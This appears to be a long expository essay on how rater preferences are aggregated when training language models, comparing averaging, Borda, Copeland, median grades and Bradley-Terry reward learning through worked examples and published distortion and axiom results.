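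Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply formally to Sen. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this person can extend the ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's premises. This utilitarian then ranks riskless outcomes by both a sum of welfare and a sum of gamble-based utilities. Under some technical conditions, the two rankings can agree only if each person's gamble-based utility is a linear function of their welfare. Anyone else who meets the premises must then maximise a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that they have not shown that the weights are equal.

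The reply depends heavily on the assumption that the ranking extends to gambles. A utilitarian who thinks people are more cautious than is good for them would reject it, because maximising expected welfare could mean choosing a gamble that everyone would refuse.

Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. A cube that is "twice as big" could have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and the ordinary meaning of the phrase doesn't determine which. Greaves argues that before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" probably didn't determine what makes one gain twice as large as another either. Harsanyi could therefore use gambles to define the unit and still be talking about well-being. This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but it can support averaging ratings only if the ratings use that unit too.

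### One gamble or separate lives

Rawls objected to the observer. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because the same person gets both. But when a policy gives A instead of B, raters 1 to 8 gain and raters 9 and 10 lose. The observer faces a 20% risk of a useless answer, but raters 9 and 10 are certain to get one, and they never agreed to take that risk.

Well before Rawls made the "original position" famous, Harsanyi had used a similar situation, in which people choose principles for society without knowing their place in it (Mandle and Reidy 2015, *Harsanyi, John C*). Kariv and Zame (2009) trace Harsanyi's and Rawls's different conclusions to how they treated uncertainty. Harsanyi's observer assigns an equal probability to being in each place and maximises expected utility, while Rawls's is not allowed to use probabilities and follows maximin, which protects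 the worst-off.

Harsanyi regarded the equal chance as a way to give everyone's interests the same weight. The observer must also judge each life by the tastes of the person living it, so the lives do not simply merge into one. Harsanyi insisted that critics had to refute all of his arguments, including the aggregation theorem, which has no observer. (A third argument relies on separability and uses no probabilities.) But the objection still partly applies to the aggregation theorem, because using Pareto for prospects also means judging a gamble by each person's chances before anyone knows who will lose.

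### Whether rater scores meet the premises

Harsanyi's argument requires utilities that come from choices between gambles. Li and colleagues wrote their score table without asking anyone about gambles. The table gives "not helpful, harmless" a score of −1, halfway between the best category at 1 and the worst at −3. If these scores are the kind of utilities Harsanyi requires, a rater should be indifferent between a useless but harmless answer and a coin toss between the best category and the worst. But someone who asks about a medicine dose would probably refuse that toss.

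A developer could ask raters such questions. The most useful question for choosing between A and B would be whether they would swap a neutral answer for an 80% chance of a helpful one. If all ten raters said no, and the developer gave each the same scale and weight, B would score higher.

It also matters whose interests a label describes. Pareto is plausible because it concerns what is good for each person, but raters often judge what other people should see. *Lessons from economics* warns that economists use "utility" both for a person's well-being and for a number that represents their preferences, which leads to mistakes. Suppose raters 7 and 8 would have been glad to get C themselves, and called it unhelpful and harmful only because it would hurt people like raters 9 and 10. The average then counts the harm to raters 9 and 10 four times instead of twice. If raters 7 and 8 had labelled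 C by its effect on themselves, its average would be 0.2 rather than −0.6.

Harsanyi made a similar distinction between what people prefer for themselves and what they prefer from an impartial point of view. His theorem combines the interests of the group's members. If the raters already judge impartially, their labels are ten opinions about what is good for everyone, and the theorem gives no reason to add those opinions up.

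### Harsanyi's theorem in language-model training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a way to estimate a population's average utility from pairwise choices, and cite Harsanyi to justify aiming for that average. In an appendix, they list his premises: each user's preferences over gambles fit expected utility, society's preferences do too and treat users symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every user is. They conclude that only the sum of utilities is compatible with these "widely accepted axioms". They acknowledge in a footnote that their own utilities are defined over outcomes known for sure, not gambles.

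This is a serious gap, because their model, like Bradley-Terry, infers utility from how consistently people choose. In an example based on Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of dangerous medical advice with a spelling error, suppose a user chooses a flawless answer over a misspelt one as consistently as the misspelt one over a dangerous one. The model then puts the misspelt answer halfway between the other two. If these were Harsanyi's utilities, the user would accept a coin toss between the dangerous answer and the flawless one to avoid a spelling mistake.

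Aouad and colleagues also assume a common unit. Their model gives every user's choices the same amount of random noise, which assumes that all users are equally consistent. They also assume that choices reveal what is good for the user, although a rater may have chosen on someone else's behalf. Their experiments don't test these assumptions. A language model simulated 200 people, using summaries of their survey answers, and estimated how likely each was to prefer one response to another. None of these comparisons involved a gamble.

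## Rules that use ranks and grades

Some rules don't require comparing rater 9's loss with rater 1's gain. The Borda count and the Copeland rule use only each rater's preferences between pairs of responses, and a rule based on median grades uses only the order of the grades. Many developers already apply Borda or Copeland without having chosen to, because these rules follow from common ways of training on comparisons.

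### The Borda count

A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, with a tie counted as half a win. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule for elections in the eighteenth century.

To apply it to the example, we assume each rater picks the response in the better category and tosses a coin if both are in the same one. Raters 1 to 6 rank A and C equally, with B last. Raters 7 and 8 prefer A to B and B to C, and raters 9 and 10 prefer B to A and A to C. The table shows how often each response wins.

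| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.45 |

A comes first, as it does under the average. But C, which averaged −0.6, now ranks above B, which averaged 0.5.

### Why training on comparisons gives the Borda count

The proof that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda counts, given unlimited data and a free score for every response, takes only a few steps. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, r(y) for the fitted score of y, and σ for the logistic function. For a single pair with score gap d = r(y) − r(z), the expected loss is

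−P(y, z) log σ(d) − P(z, y) log σ(−d).

Widening the gap lowers the first term at the rate P(y, z)(1 − σ(d)) and raises the second at the rate P(z, y)σ(d). The two shares add up to 1, so the net slope is

σ(d) − P(y, z),

which is the win rate the model predicts minus the actual one. The score r(y) appears in the pairs that y forms with every other response, and at the minimum those slopes must cancel:

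Σ over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ over z ≠ y of P(y, z).

The fitted model therefore gets each response's total wins right, even if it gets individual pairs slightly wrong. Now add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. Since σ(0) = ½, the left side becomes f(r(y)), where

f(t) = Σ over all z of σ(t − r(z)).

This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. The right side is y's total wins plus a constant, so it ranks responses by Borda count. A response therefore has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

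In the example, setting B's score to 0 gives fitted scores of about 0.44 for C and 1.33 for A. The model predicts that A beats B 79% of the time, A beats C 71% of the time and C beats B 61% of the time. These predictions are close to the true rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, so a developer who looked only at the fit would see nothing wrong.

The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. Trainers often add a penalty on large scores, because otherwise the score of a response that always wins would grow forever. This penalty only adds another increasing term to f. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for total wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

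They also tested this in a small simulation where the options were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option was worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still a. The average rose smoothly, but the Borda count dropped from about 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. The scores learned in training closely followed the Borda count rather than the average.

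### Percentiles in place of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that explains the difference. Let Fᵢ(u) be the percentile of utility u among all the utilities that rater i assigns to the available responses, with ties counted as half. Then

Borda(y) = average over raters of Fᵢ(uᵢ(y)).

The utilitarian average has the same form, with uᵢ(y) in place of Fᵢ(uᵢ(y)). So Borda also adds numbers across raters, but it first replaces each utility with its percentile on that rater's scale. The percentiles in the next table leave out each response's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

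| Raters | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 7–8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9–10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Rater 1 sees a gap of 0.5 points between C and B, which Borda turns into 0.75. Rater 7 sees a gap of 3.5 points in the other direction, which Borda turns into 0.5. One point on the original scale thus counts about ten times as much for rater 1 as for rater 7. Range normalisation also put C above B, but it kept the relative sizes of each rater's own gaps, which Borda discards.

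If a rater's utilities follow a roughly normal curve, percentiles flatten at both ends, so Borda gives less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than the average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this could be good or bad. It limits the influence of people with extreme views, which could be dangerous to cater to, but it also limits the influence of people with a lot at stake.

Their main example is a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave it out, while poorer students need the information to work out whether they can afford college. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by 20 for each of the other 20%. Average utility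 then rises by 3.2. With only two responses, though, the Borda count is just the share of raters who prefer each one, so the answer without the grant wins by 0.8 to 0.2, and would do so even if the gain were 2,000.

Part of the problem in this story is that the customers are richer than students in general, which a developer could correct for by reweighting. But even if 40% of the raters had low incomes, the mild preference of the other 60% would still win.

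Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and the average give the same order if raters' deviations from the average are independent draws from the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This assumption is plausible when disagreement is mostly noise. It fails in the example, because the ten raters agree completely about B and are sharply divided about C.

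The same thing happens when one dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. They attribute the last figure to Borda, because a harmful response can still score well if it is more helpful than most. But averaging scores allows the same kind of compensation, and they did not train a model on average scores, so the experiment doesn't show that Borda made things worse.

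### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule, because every share P(y, z) becomes 1 or 0. A response's total wins are then the number of alternatives that a majority likes less, and ranking by that number is the Copeland rule.

In the example, A has two majority wins, C one and B none, the same order as under Borda.

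Copeland's rule ignores both the size of a majority and the strength of individual preferences, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. This makes sense if the minority labels are mistakes, since a majority of independent raters is more reliable than a single rater. But if the minority labels reflect different interests, the minority has no influence on the result of that comparison. Copeland's rule always ranks a response first if it beats every other response by majority, but Borda does not guarantee this.

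A developer can collect data before choosing between the two rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that both can be computed from the shares P(y, z), so a model that predicts those shares could serve for either. They also show that, among rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking, only Borda and its rescalings can be recovered from pairwise shares. Counting first choices, for example, requires knowing at least each rater's favourite.

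### Median grades

Grades can distinguish a rater who finds both responses excellent from one who finds both useless, which comparisons can't, and using grades doesn't require a score table. *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) proposes that voters grade every candidate in words on a shared scale, such as one from "excellent" down to "to reject", and that the candidate with the highest median grade wins.

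Using the median grade requires the grades to mean the same to everyone and to have a fixed order, but nobody has to say how far apart they are. Balinski and Laraki argue that adding up points is meaningless unless each extra point has the same significance anywhere on the scale. In competitive diving, for example, going from 9 to 9½ is much harder than going from 4½ to 5. Moving "neutral helpful" from 0.5 to 0.61 was enough to reverse the order of A's and B's averages, but changing the numbers without changing the order of the grades cannot affect which grade is the median. Severe and lenient raters remain a problem because they use the shared grades differently.

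The median of ten labels, sorted from best to worst, is given by the fifth and sixth. These are "helpful, harmless" for both A and C and "neutral helpful, harmless" for B, so A and C tie above B. Balinski and Laraki break ties by moving outwards from the middle. A's fourth and seventh labels are both "helpful, harmless", while C's seventh is "not helpful, harmful", so A wins. The final order is again A, C, B.

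Balinski and Laraki present their rule as a partial answer to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who asked whether a mild majority should be able to override a minority that cares intensely. The median sometimes lets the minority win, but not for B and C, and one of their theorems explains why. They call two candidates polarised if, of any two voters, neither grades both candidates higher than the other voter does. They prove that in large electorates theirs is the only method that meets some basic conditions and agrees with majority rule on polarised pairs. B and C are polarised because all ten raters gave B the same grade. Six raters prefer C, so C wins under majority rule, and it also has the higher median.

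The median has one clear advantage over majority rule. If one response's grades dominate another's, as A's dominate C's, the median never ranks the first response lower. Balinski and Laraki show that majority rule can, using grades from a 2012 poll on the French presidential election. François Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's, but the same grades could have been distributed among the voters so that Sarkozy won by 60% to 26%. Borda and Copeland can fail in the same way, since both reduce to majority rule with only two options.

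But under a median rule, raters who have no preference between the two responses can change which one ranks higher. Suppose three more people join the panel and call both B and C unhelpful and harmful. B's median stays at "neutral helpful", but C now has six labels at the top and seven at the bottom, so its median falls from the best category to the worst and B overtakes it. Macé criticizes median rules for this failure of separability. The average and the Borda count avoid it, because raters who are indifferent between two responses add the same amount to each.

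### Which alternatives the raters saw

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it was compared with. Suppose the developer also samples a refusal, E, which all ten raters call unhelpful but harmless. All ten prefer B to E, while six prefer C to E and the other four prefer E to C. B's Borda count rises to 0.53 and C's to 0.50, so B is now ahead of C, although no rater changed their mind about either.

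This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, and in training it gives influence to whoever chooses the alternatives. These usually come from a language model, so the ranking of B and C can depend on how often that model refuses. Copeland is more stable in this case, because both B and C beat E and each gains one win. To reverse their order, the developer would have to add responses that lose to B but beat C. The median isn't affected as long as raters grade each response on its own merits, but someone who has just read a refusal may be more generous to B.

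Near-duplicate responses can also reverse the order of two other responses. Suppose the sample contains the original three responses and D, which all ten raters call unhelpful and harmful. C stays narrowly ahead of B, by 0.57 to 0.53. Adding a lightly reworded version of D puts B ahead by 0.65 to 0.63, even though the second copy contains no new information about what people want. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models make this likely because they produce many paraphrases of the same few answers.

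In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates and propose a correction. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, so two versions of D share roughly the influence that one would have had. When they trained neural networks with both methods, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more. The correction depends on a measure of distance between texts, so someone still has to decide when two answers count as the same. For example, two medical answers that differ only in the dose are close by most measures of wording, even though the difference may matter to a patient.

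### Reasons to misreport

Borda also gives raters a reason to lie about responses they care little about. With the refusal E in the sample, B leads C by 0.53 to 0.50. If raters 1 and 2, who prefer C to B, falsely rank the refusal above B, then B drops to 0.47 and C leads again. The reward model also wrongly learns that some people prefer a refusal to an adequate answer.

Balinski and Laraki make the same complaint about adding up points. In an analysis of a real figure-skating competition, they found that each of the nine judges could have produced exactly the final ranking they wanted by changing only their own scores. The average in the example is just as easy to manipulate. If rater 9 moved A from "not helpful, harmless" to "not helpful, harmful", A's average would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and B would win. A's median would not change, because rater 9's label was already below the median. Balinski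 and Laraki claim only that the median greatly reduces opportunities for manipulation. A rater whose honest grade is above the median can still pull it down by lying.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers x to y, Borda ranks x higher, because x beats y directly and wins at least as often as y against every other response. The fitted scores also put x higher if each response has its own free score. But a reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes all scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model can then fail to score x above y, even when every rater prefers x.

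They study a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features, which is what a reward model computes if developers train only its last layer. A simple version of their construction uses two features and three responses: K with features (2, 1), L with (1, 1) and M with (0, 0). Two thirds of the raters score a response by adding its first feature to three times its second, so they prefer K to L and L to M. The other third dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank the responses in the reverse order. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero.

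Now add M′, which is like M except that its first feature is 0.01 lower and its second 0.005 higher. The larger group values M′ at −0.01 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.005, the smaller group values it at 0.01, and both value M at 0. Everyone prefers M′. But the fitted reward for M′ is about −0.005, so M ranks higher. Ge and colleagues add similar near-copies of K and L so that the extra responses barely change the fit. (Their published proof contains an incorrect weight, as Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, but it can be corrected.)

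The disputed comparisons override the unanimous one because the unanimous one has little effect on the loss. M and M′ are so similar that any moderate weights predict a win rate close to 50% between them. Fitting the disputed comparisons, where the features differ a lot, reduces the loss far more, so those comparisons determine the weights.

The failure can still occur with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They recover unanimity for linear rewards, but in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart.

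Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee unanimity if it must output a linear reward and uses only the majority preference in each pair. Their solution allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top down, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those that can still go there. Nasipuri and colleagues instead penalise a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it violates. On a real dataset with each rater's labels, this led to 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

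It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. The two responses in the construction's reversed pair are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly would do little harm, and large groups of raters seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training in which a few written principles replace raters. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

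The failure comes from fitting comparisons. Averaging the raters' utilities would avoid it here, because if each rater's utility is a weighted sum of the features, so is the average. For the two groups above, the average weights are 1/3 and 2, which put M′ above M. A linear model trained on the raters' utilities could learn those weights exactly, but it would need the numerical scores that rank-based rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

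### Does Borda favour broadly acceptable answers?

The usual defence of Borda is that it rewards compromise. Halpern and colleagues write that it favours "breadth of acceptability" over depth of support, so it selects a response that no group strongly objects to over one that a narrow majority prefers.

Borda can reject the option with the highest average even when a majority prefers that option to each alternative. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second option is worth 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and the third is worth 2 for everyone. The first has the highest average and beats both others by majority, so Copeland would choose it too. Borda picks the second because 90% of people prefer it to the third. It is debatable whether this counts in Borda's favour. Halpern and colleagues also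 report the classic criticism that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

The defence fits the ten raters badly. B is the only response that all ten found acceptable, yet Borda ranks it last, behind one that four of them called unhelpful and harmful. Borda scores a response only by how it compares with the alternatives, and six raters ranked B below both. B's score doesn't reflect the fact that those six still found it acceptable.

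Adding the refusal E to the sample moved B above C. With ten different refusals, all labelled like E, B would also move above A, because all ten raters prefer B to a refusal but raters 9 and 10 rate A no better than a refusal. As the share of refusals grows, the Borda count approaches the share of raters who think a response is better than no answer, which is 100% for B, 90% for A (counting ties as half) and 60% for C. So Borda measures broad acceptability if the sample contains enough borderline acceptable responses, but a model that has already learned to give good answers will seldom produce such responses.

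## Whether pairwise comparisons can recover the average

In the example, the Borda count and the average both rank A first, but they rank B and C differently. If raters only say which of two responses is better, a developer who wants the average has no guarantee that more data or a cleverer method will remove this difference.

### Two populations with the same choices

Suppose first that raters always pick the response they prefer. Whether raters 9 and 10 lose 1.5 or 150 from A, the data would show eight choices for A and two for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method of learning from such choices ranks responses differently from the average for some population, even with unlimited samples of every pair.

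Pairwise choices reveal more when raters are inconsistent. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the scores in the table as utilities. Raters 1 to 6 prefer C to B by 0.5, so they pick C 62% of the time. The other four prefer B by 3.5 and pick it 97% of the time. B wins 61% of its comparisons with C, although six of the ten raters prefer C, and the Borda count now gives the same order as the average: A, B, C. This result assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which choice data cannot test.

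Even so, the choices do not determine the average. The table shows two populations that compare A with B.

| | Raters 1–8 | Raters 9–10 | Choices for A | Average gain from A over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First population | Prefer A by 0.5, pick it 62% of the time | Prefer B by 1.5, pick A 18% of the time | 53.4% | 0.10 |
| Second population | Prefer A by 0.65, pick it 66% of the time | Prefer B by 3.07, pick A 4% of the time | 53.4% | −0.09 |

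A is better on average in the first population and B in the second, but a developer who doesn't know which rater made which choice sees 53.4% in both. Adding raters would only make the 53.4% estimate more precise. The populations look the same because the logistic curve flattens out. Raters 9 and 10 prefer B twice as strongly in the second population, but they were already picking it most of the time, so their choices can't change much.

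Halpern and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen with any curve that isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the share of choices for A would be one half plus a constant times the average gain, so the average could be read off directly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, because anonymous choices don't reveal the expected reward, neither standard RLHF nor direct preference optimisation can be relied on to find the policy that maximises it.

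### When the rankings agree anyway

The Borda count gives the same order as the average when disagreement is distributed identically across responses, but the ten raters don't meet this condition. Each rater's utility for a response is the response's average plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent draws from one distribution, the difference between two of them has the same distribution for every pair of responses, and that distribution is symmetric around zero. The share of raters who prefer x to y is then an increasing function of the gap between the averages of x and y, and the function is the same for every pair. A response with a higher average therefore does better against every other response and has a higher Borda count.

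### How much a method can lose

If no method can always find the response with the highest average, it still matters how bad its choice can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the method has unlimited comparisons. Distortion is then the largest value, over all populations, of

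best attainable average utility / average utility of the trained policy.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.875 and 0.6, so always giving A would score 1.5 times as high as always giving C. This ratio depends on where zero falls on the scale. On the original table's scale, C's average is negative, so the ratio is meaningless.

Gölz and colleagues assume that every rater picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function. The parameter η, which they call β, sets how sharp the choices are and is the same for everyone. With η at 10, a rater picks the better response 73% of the time when the gap in u is 0.1, and almost always when it is 1. This randomness makes a useful guarantee possible, because Borda's distortion would be infinite if raters always picked the response they preferred.

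Their main tool is a pair of straight lines that enclose the logistic curve. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and P(x, y) for the share of choices that x wins against y. The upper line gives

P(x, y) − ½ ≤ η (U(x)/4 − ℓ U(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is not negative. So U(y) can be at most 1/(4ℓ) times U(x), and this factor works out as

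K = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is close to η/2 once η is large.

A Borda winner needs to do well against the typical opponent, but it may lose to the response with the highest average. Gölz and colleagues must therefore use the straight-line bounds twice, which squares the factor. They also show that for large η, Borda's distortion is at least about η. Bradley-Terry training with no drift penalty always gives the Borda winner, so its distortion is at least about η and at most of order η².

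| Sharpness η | Choices for the better response at a gap of 0.1 | K | Upper bound for Borda (K²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.00 | 100 |

No method can guarantee better than K if each rater makes one comparison. Suppose η = 10 and one response in a large set is special. About 4.8% of raters value the special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. When it is compared with another response, the small group nearly always picks it, and the large group picks the other response 52.5% of the time. These effects cancel out, so every pair of responses splits 50–50 and no method can tell which one is special. But the special response has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095.

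If each rater makes several comparisons, a method could in principle identify the special response from the pattern in each rater's answers. The bound still holds for any method, such as Borda, that rarely picks a response that loses to every other one.

### Nash learning and the maximal lottery

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses a preference model to predict how often raters would choose one response over another, rather than giving each response a score. Developers then look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In practice, they approximate this by training the policy against versions of itself.

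The guarantee follows because the policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Applying the inequality once then limits the loss to K.

For a fixed set of responses and no drift penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that assigns probabilities to the options instead of picking a single winner. If one response beats every other by majority, as A does, the lottery always picks it. But majorities can also run in a circle. Suppose two of ten raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, four rank them Y, Z, X, and four rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by six to four, Y beats Z by six to four, and Z beats X by eight to two. The maximal lottery gives X 20%, Y 60% and Z 20%, and a response drawn from it wins exactly half the time against any of the three. A reward model would have to put the three in some order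 or score them all the same, and either would hide the circle.

When training penalizes drift from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy that stays at least as close to the reference. The limit is still K, however the developer samples the comparisons. Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery either, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

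But the best possible guarantee can be weak. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of customers lose 1 when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20. Even if customers choose at random, with probabilities set by those gaps, the answer without the grant wins 58% of the time. With only two answers and no drift penalty, Nash learning picks the winner, as Borda does. If each customer's worse answer counts as zero, the average utility is 0.8 without the grant and 4 with it, so picking the winner loses a factor of five. This loss is well within the guarantee, because scaling the largest gap to 1 makes η equal to 20 and K equal to 10.

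### Where the comparisons come from

The results for Bradley-Terry training get much worse when the policy has to stay near a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction has three responses, F, G and H, and the numbers below illustrate it for η = 10.

Suppose nearly all raters value response H at 1, F at 0.1 and G at 0, while two raters in 10,000 value G at 1 and both H and F at 0. F's average is about 0.1 and G's is 0.0002. Both almost always lose to H, but G wins about 2.5 comparisons in 10,000 against it, because of the few raters who prefer G, while F wins about 2.2. If the developer shows raters H about 22,000 times as often as F or G, these rare wins against H outweigh F's 73% win rate against G, and the reward model scores G above F. If the reference policy almost never produces H, a policy that must stay close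 to it can only choose between F and G. It chooses G, and average utility is about 500 times lower than if it had chosen F.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, showed that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy, and is not inherent in RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and the results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

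- Gölz and colleagues let the two distributions differ without limit. Oko and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two is at most B.
- Gölz and colleagues use the fitted rewards as they are. Oko and colleagues clip them, which stops extreme values from steering the policy.

Both papers assume that raters follow Bradley-Terry models with the same sharpness. Under the newer assumptions, distortion is of order ηB, up to logarithmic factors, in what Oko and colleagues call a representative range of penalty strengths. If the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, distortion is of order η, which is optimal up to a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from all but extreme mismatches as relatively moderate.

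The example with F, G and H is extreme. Most raters love H, so the reward model scores it far above F and G, and training would shift the policy towards H if it could. The loss can approach a factor of 500 only if the reference policy's probability of H is below exp(−500).

That is more plausible for language models than it sounds, because B concerns whole responses. Suppose two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) differ by a factor of 1.1, always in the same direction. Over 500 tokens the ratio grows to 1.1⁵⁰⁰, whose natural logarithm is about 48. Developers avoid this problem if they collect fresh comparisons of the reference model's own responses, but may face it if they reuse comparisons of another model's responses. The guarantee for Nash learning doesn't depend on B.

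If the two responses in a comparison aren't sampled independently, the distortion of Bradley-Terry training can be arbitrarily large, however small η is. Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### The Sign Estimator

A worst-case bound has to cover every possible population, however strange. Aouad and colleagues instead make an assumption about how people differ, which lets them recover the order of the averages exactly.

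They start from a different explanation of what goes wrong in Bradley-Terry training. Suppose each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' weights in which each rater counts according to the variance of their choices, so the raters with the strongest preferences have the least influence. A rater who splits 62 to 38 on a typical pair counts about eight times as much as one who splits 97 to 3.

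The Sign Estimator changes only the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on how confidently the reward model predicts each choice, while the Sign Estimator's loss depends only on how often the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. This loss is lowest when the model agrees with the majority of choices in every pair. The model then ranks the response with the higher average reward across raters first whenever that response wins more than half of the choices.

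Aouad and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that utilities are symmetric around their average, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average, somebody else likes it less by the same amount. For general utilities, they state this assumption for one response at a time, which is slightly too weak. Suppose three equal groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 for response x, and by 0, 1 and −1 for response y. Each response's deviations are symmetric, but the differences (x minus y) are −1, −1 and 2. Even if x's average is 0.1 higher than y's, x wins only 49% of the choices. The proof also requires the differences to be symmetric, which they are if the raters' utilities jointly follow a normal distribution, a common assumption in economics.

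In simulations of people whose preferences did not have to be symmetric, the Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the reward model's weight vector and the true average from 63° with standard training to 41°. The share of cases where the model disagreed with the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. These are substantial gains for a change of loss function, though 41° is still a large error. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

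The symmetry assumption fails in the most worrying cases, where a small group has a lot at stake. Aouad and colleagues show how standard training fails with an example in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by at least 3. The alternative has the higher average, but standard training picks the majority's option. The Sign Estimator does too, because that option wins about 53% of the choices. The two methods always agree when there are only two options.

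### Asking each rater a second question

Some goals depend on more than the average. A developer might penalize disagreement, for example by ranking responses by their average utility minus α times the standard deviation of raters' utilities. A has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of zero, so B ranks higher if α is above 0.125.

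One comparison per rater isn't enough to recover the average reward. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If half the raters have exactly opposite preferences to the other half, every pair splits 50–50, whether those preferences are strong or very weak. A 50–50 split can also have other causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota, in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish lasting differences between raters from momentary inconsistency and from answers like "neither" that a forced choice hides.

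Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out what a second comparison adds. In their main model, raters always pick the response they prefer, and a rater's utility is again a weighted sum of features. Consider two populations:

- In the first, half the raters want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality.
- In the second, half the raters want formal answers, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length.

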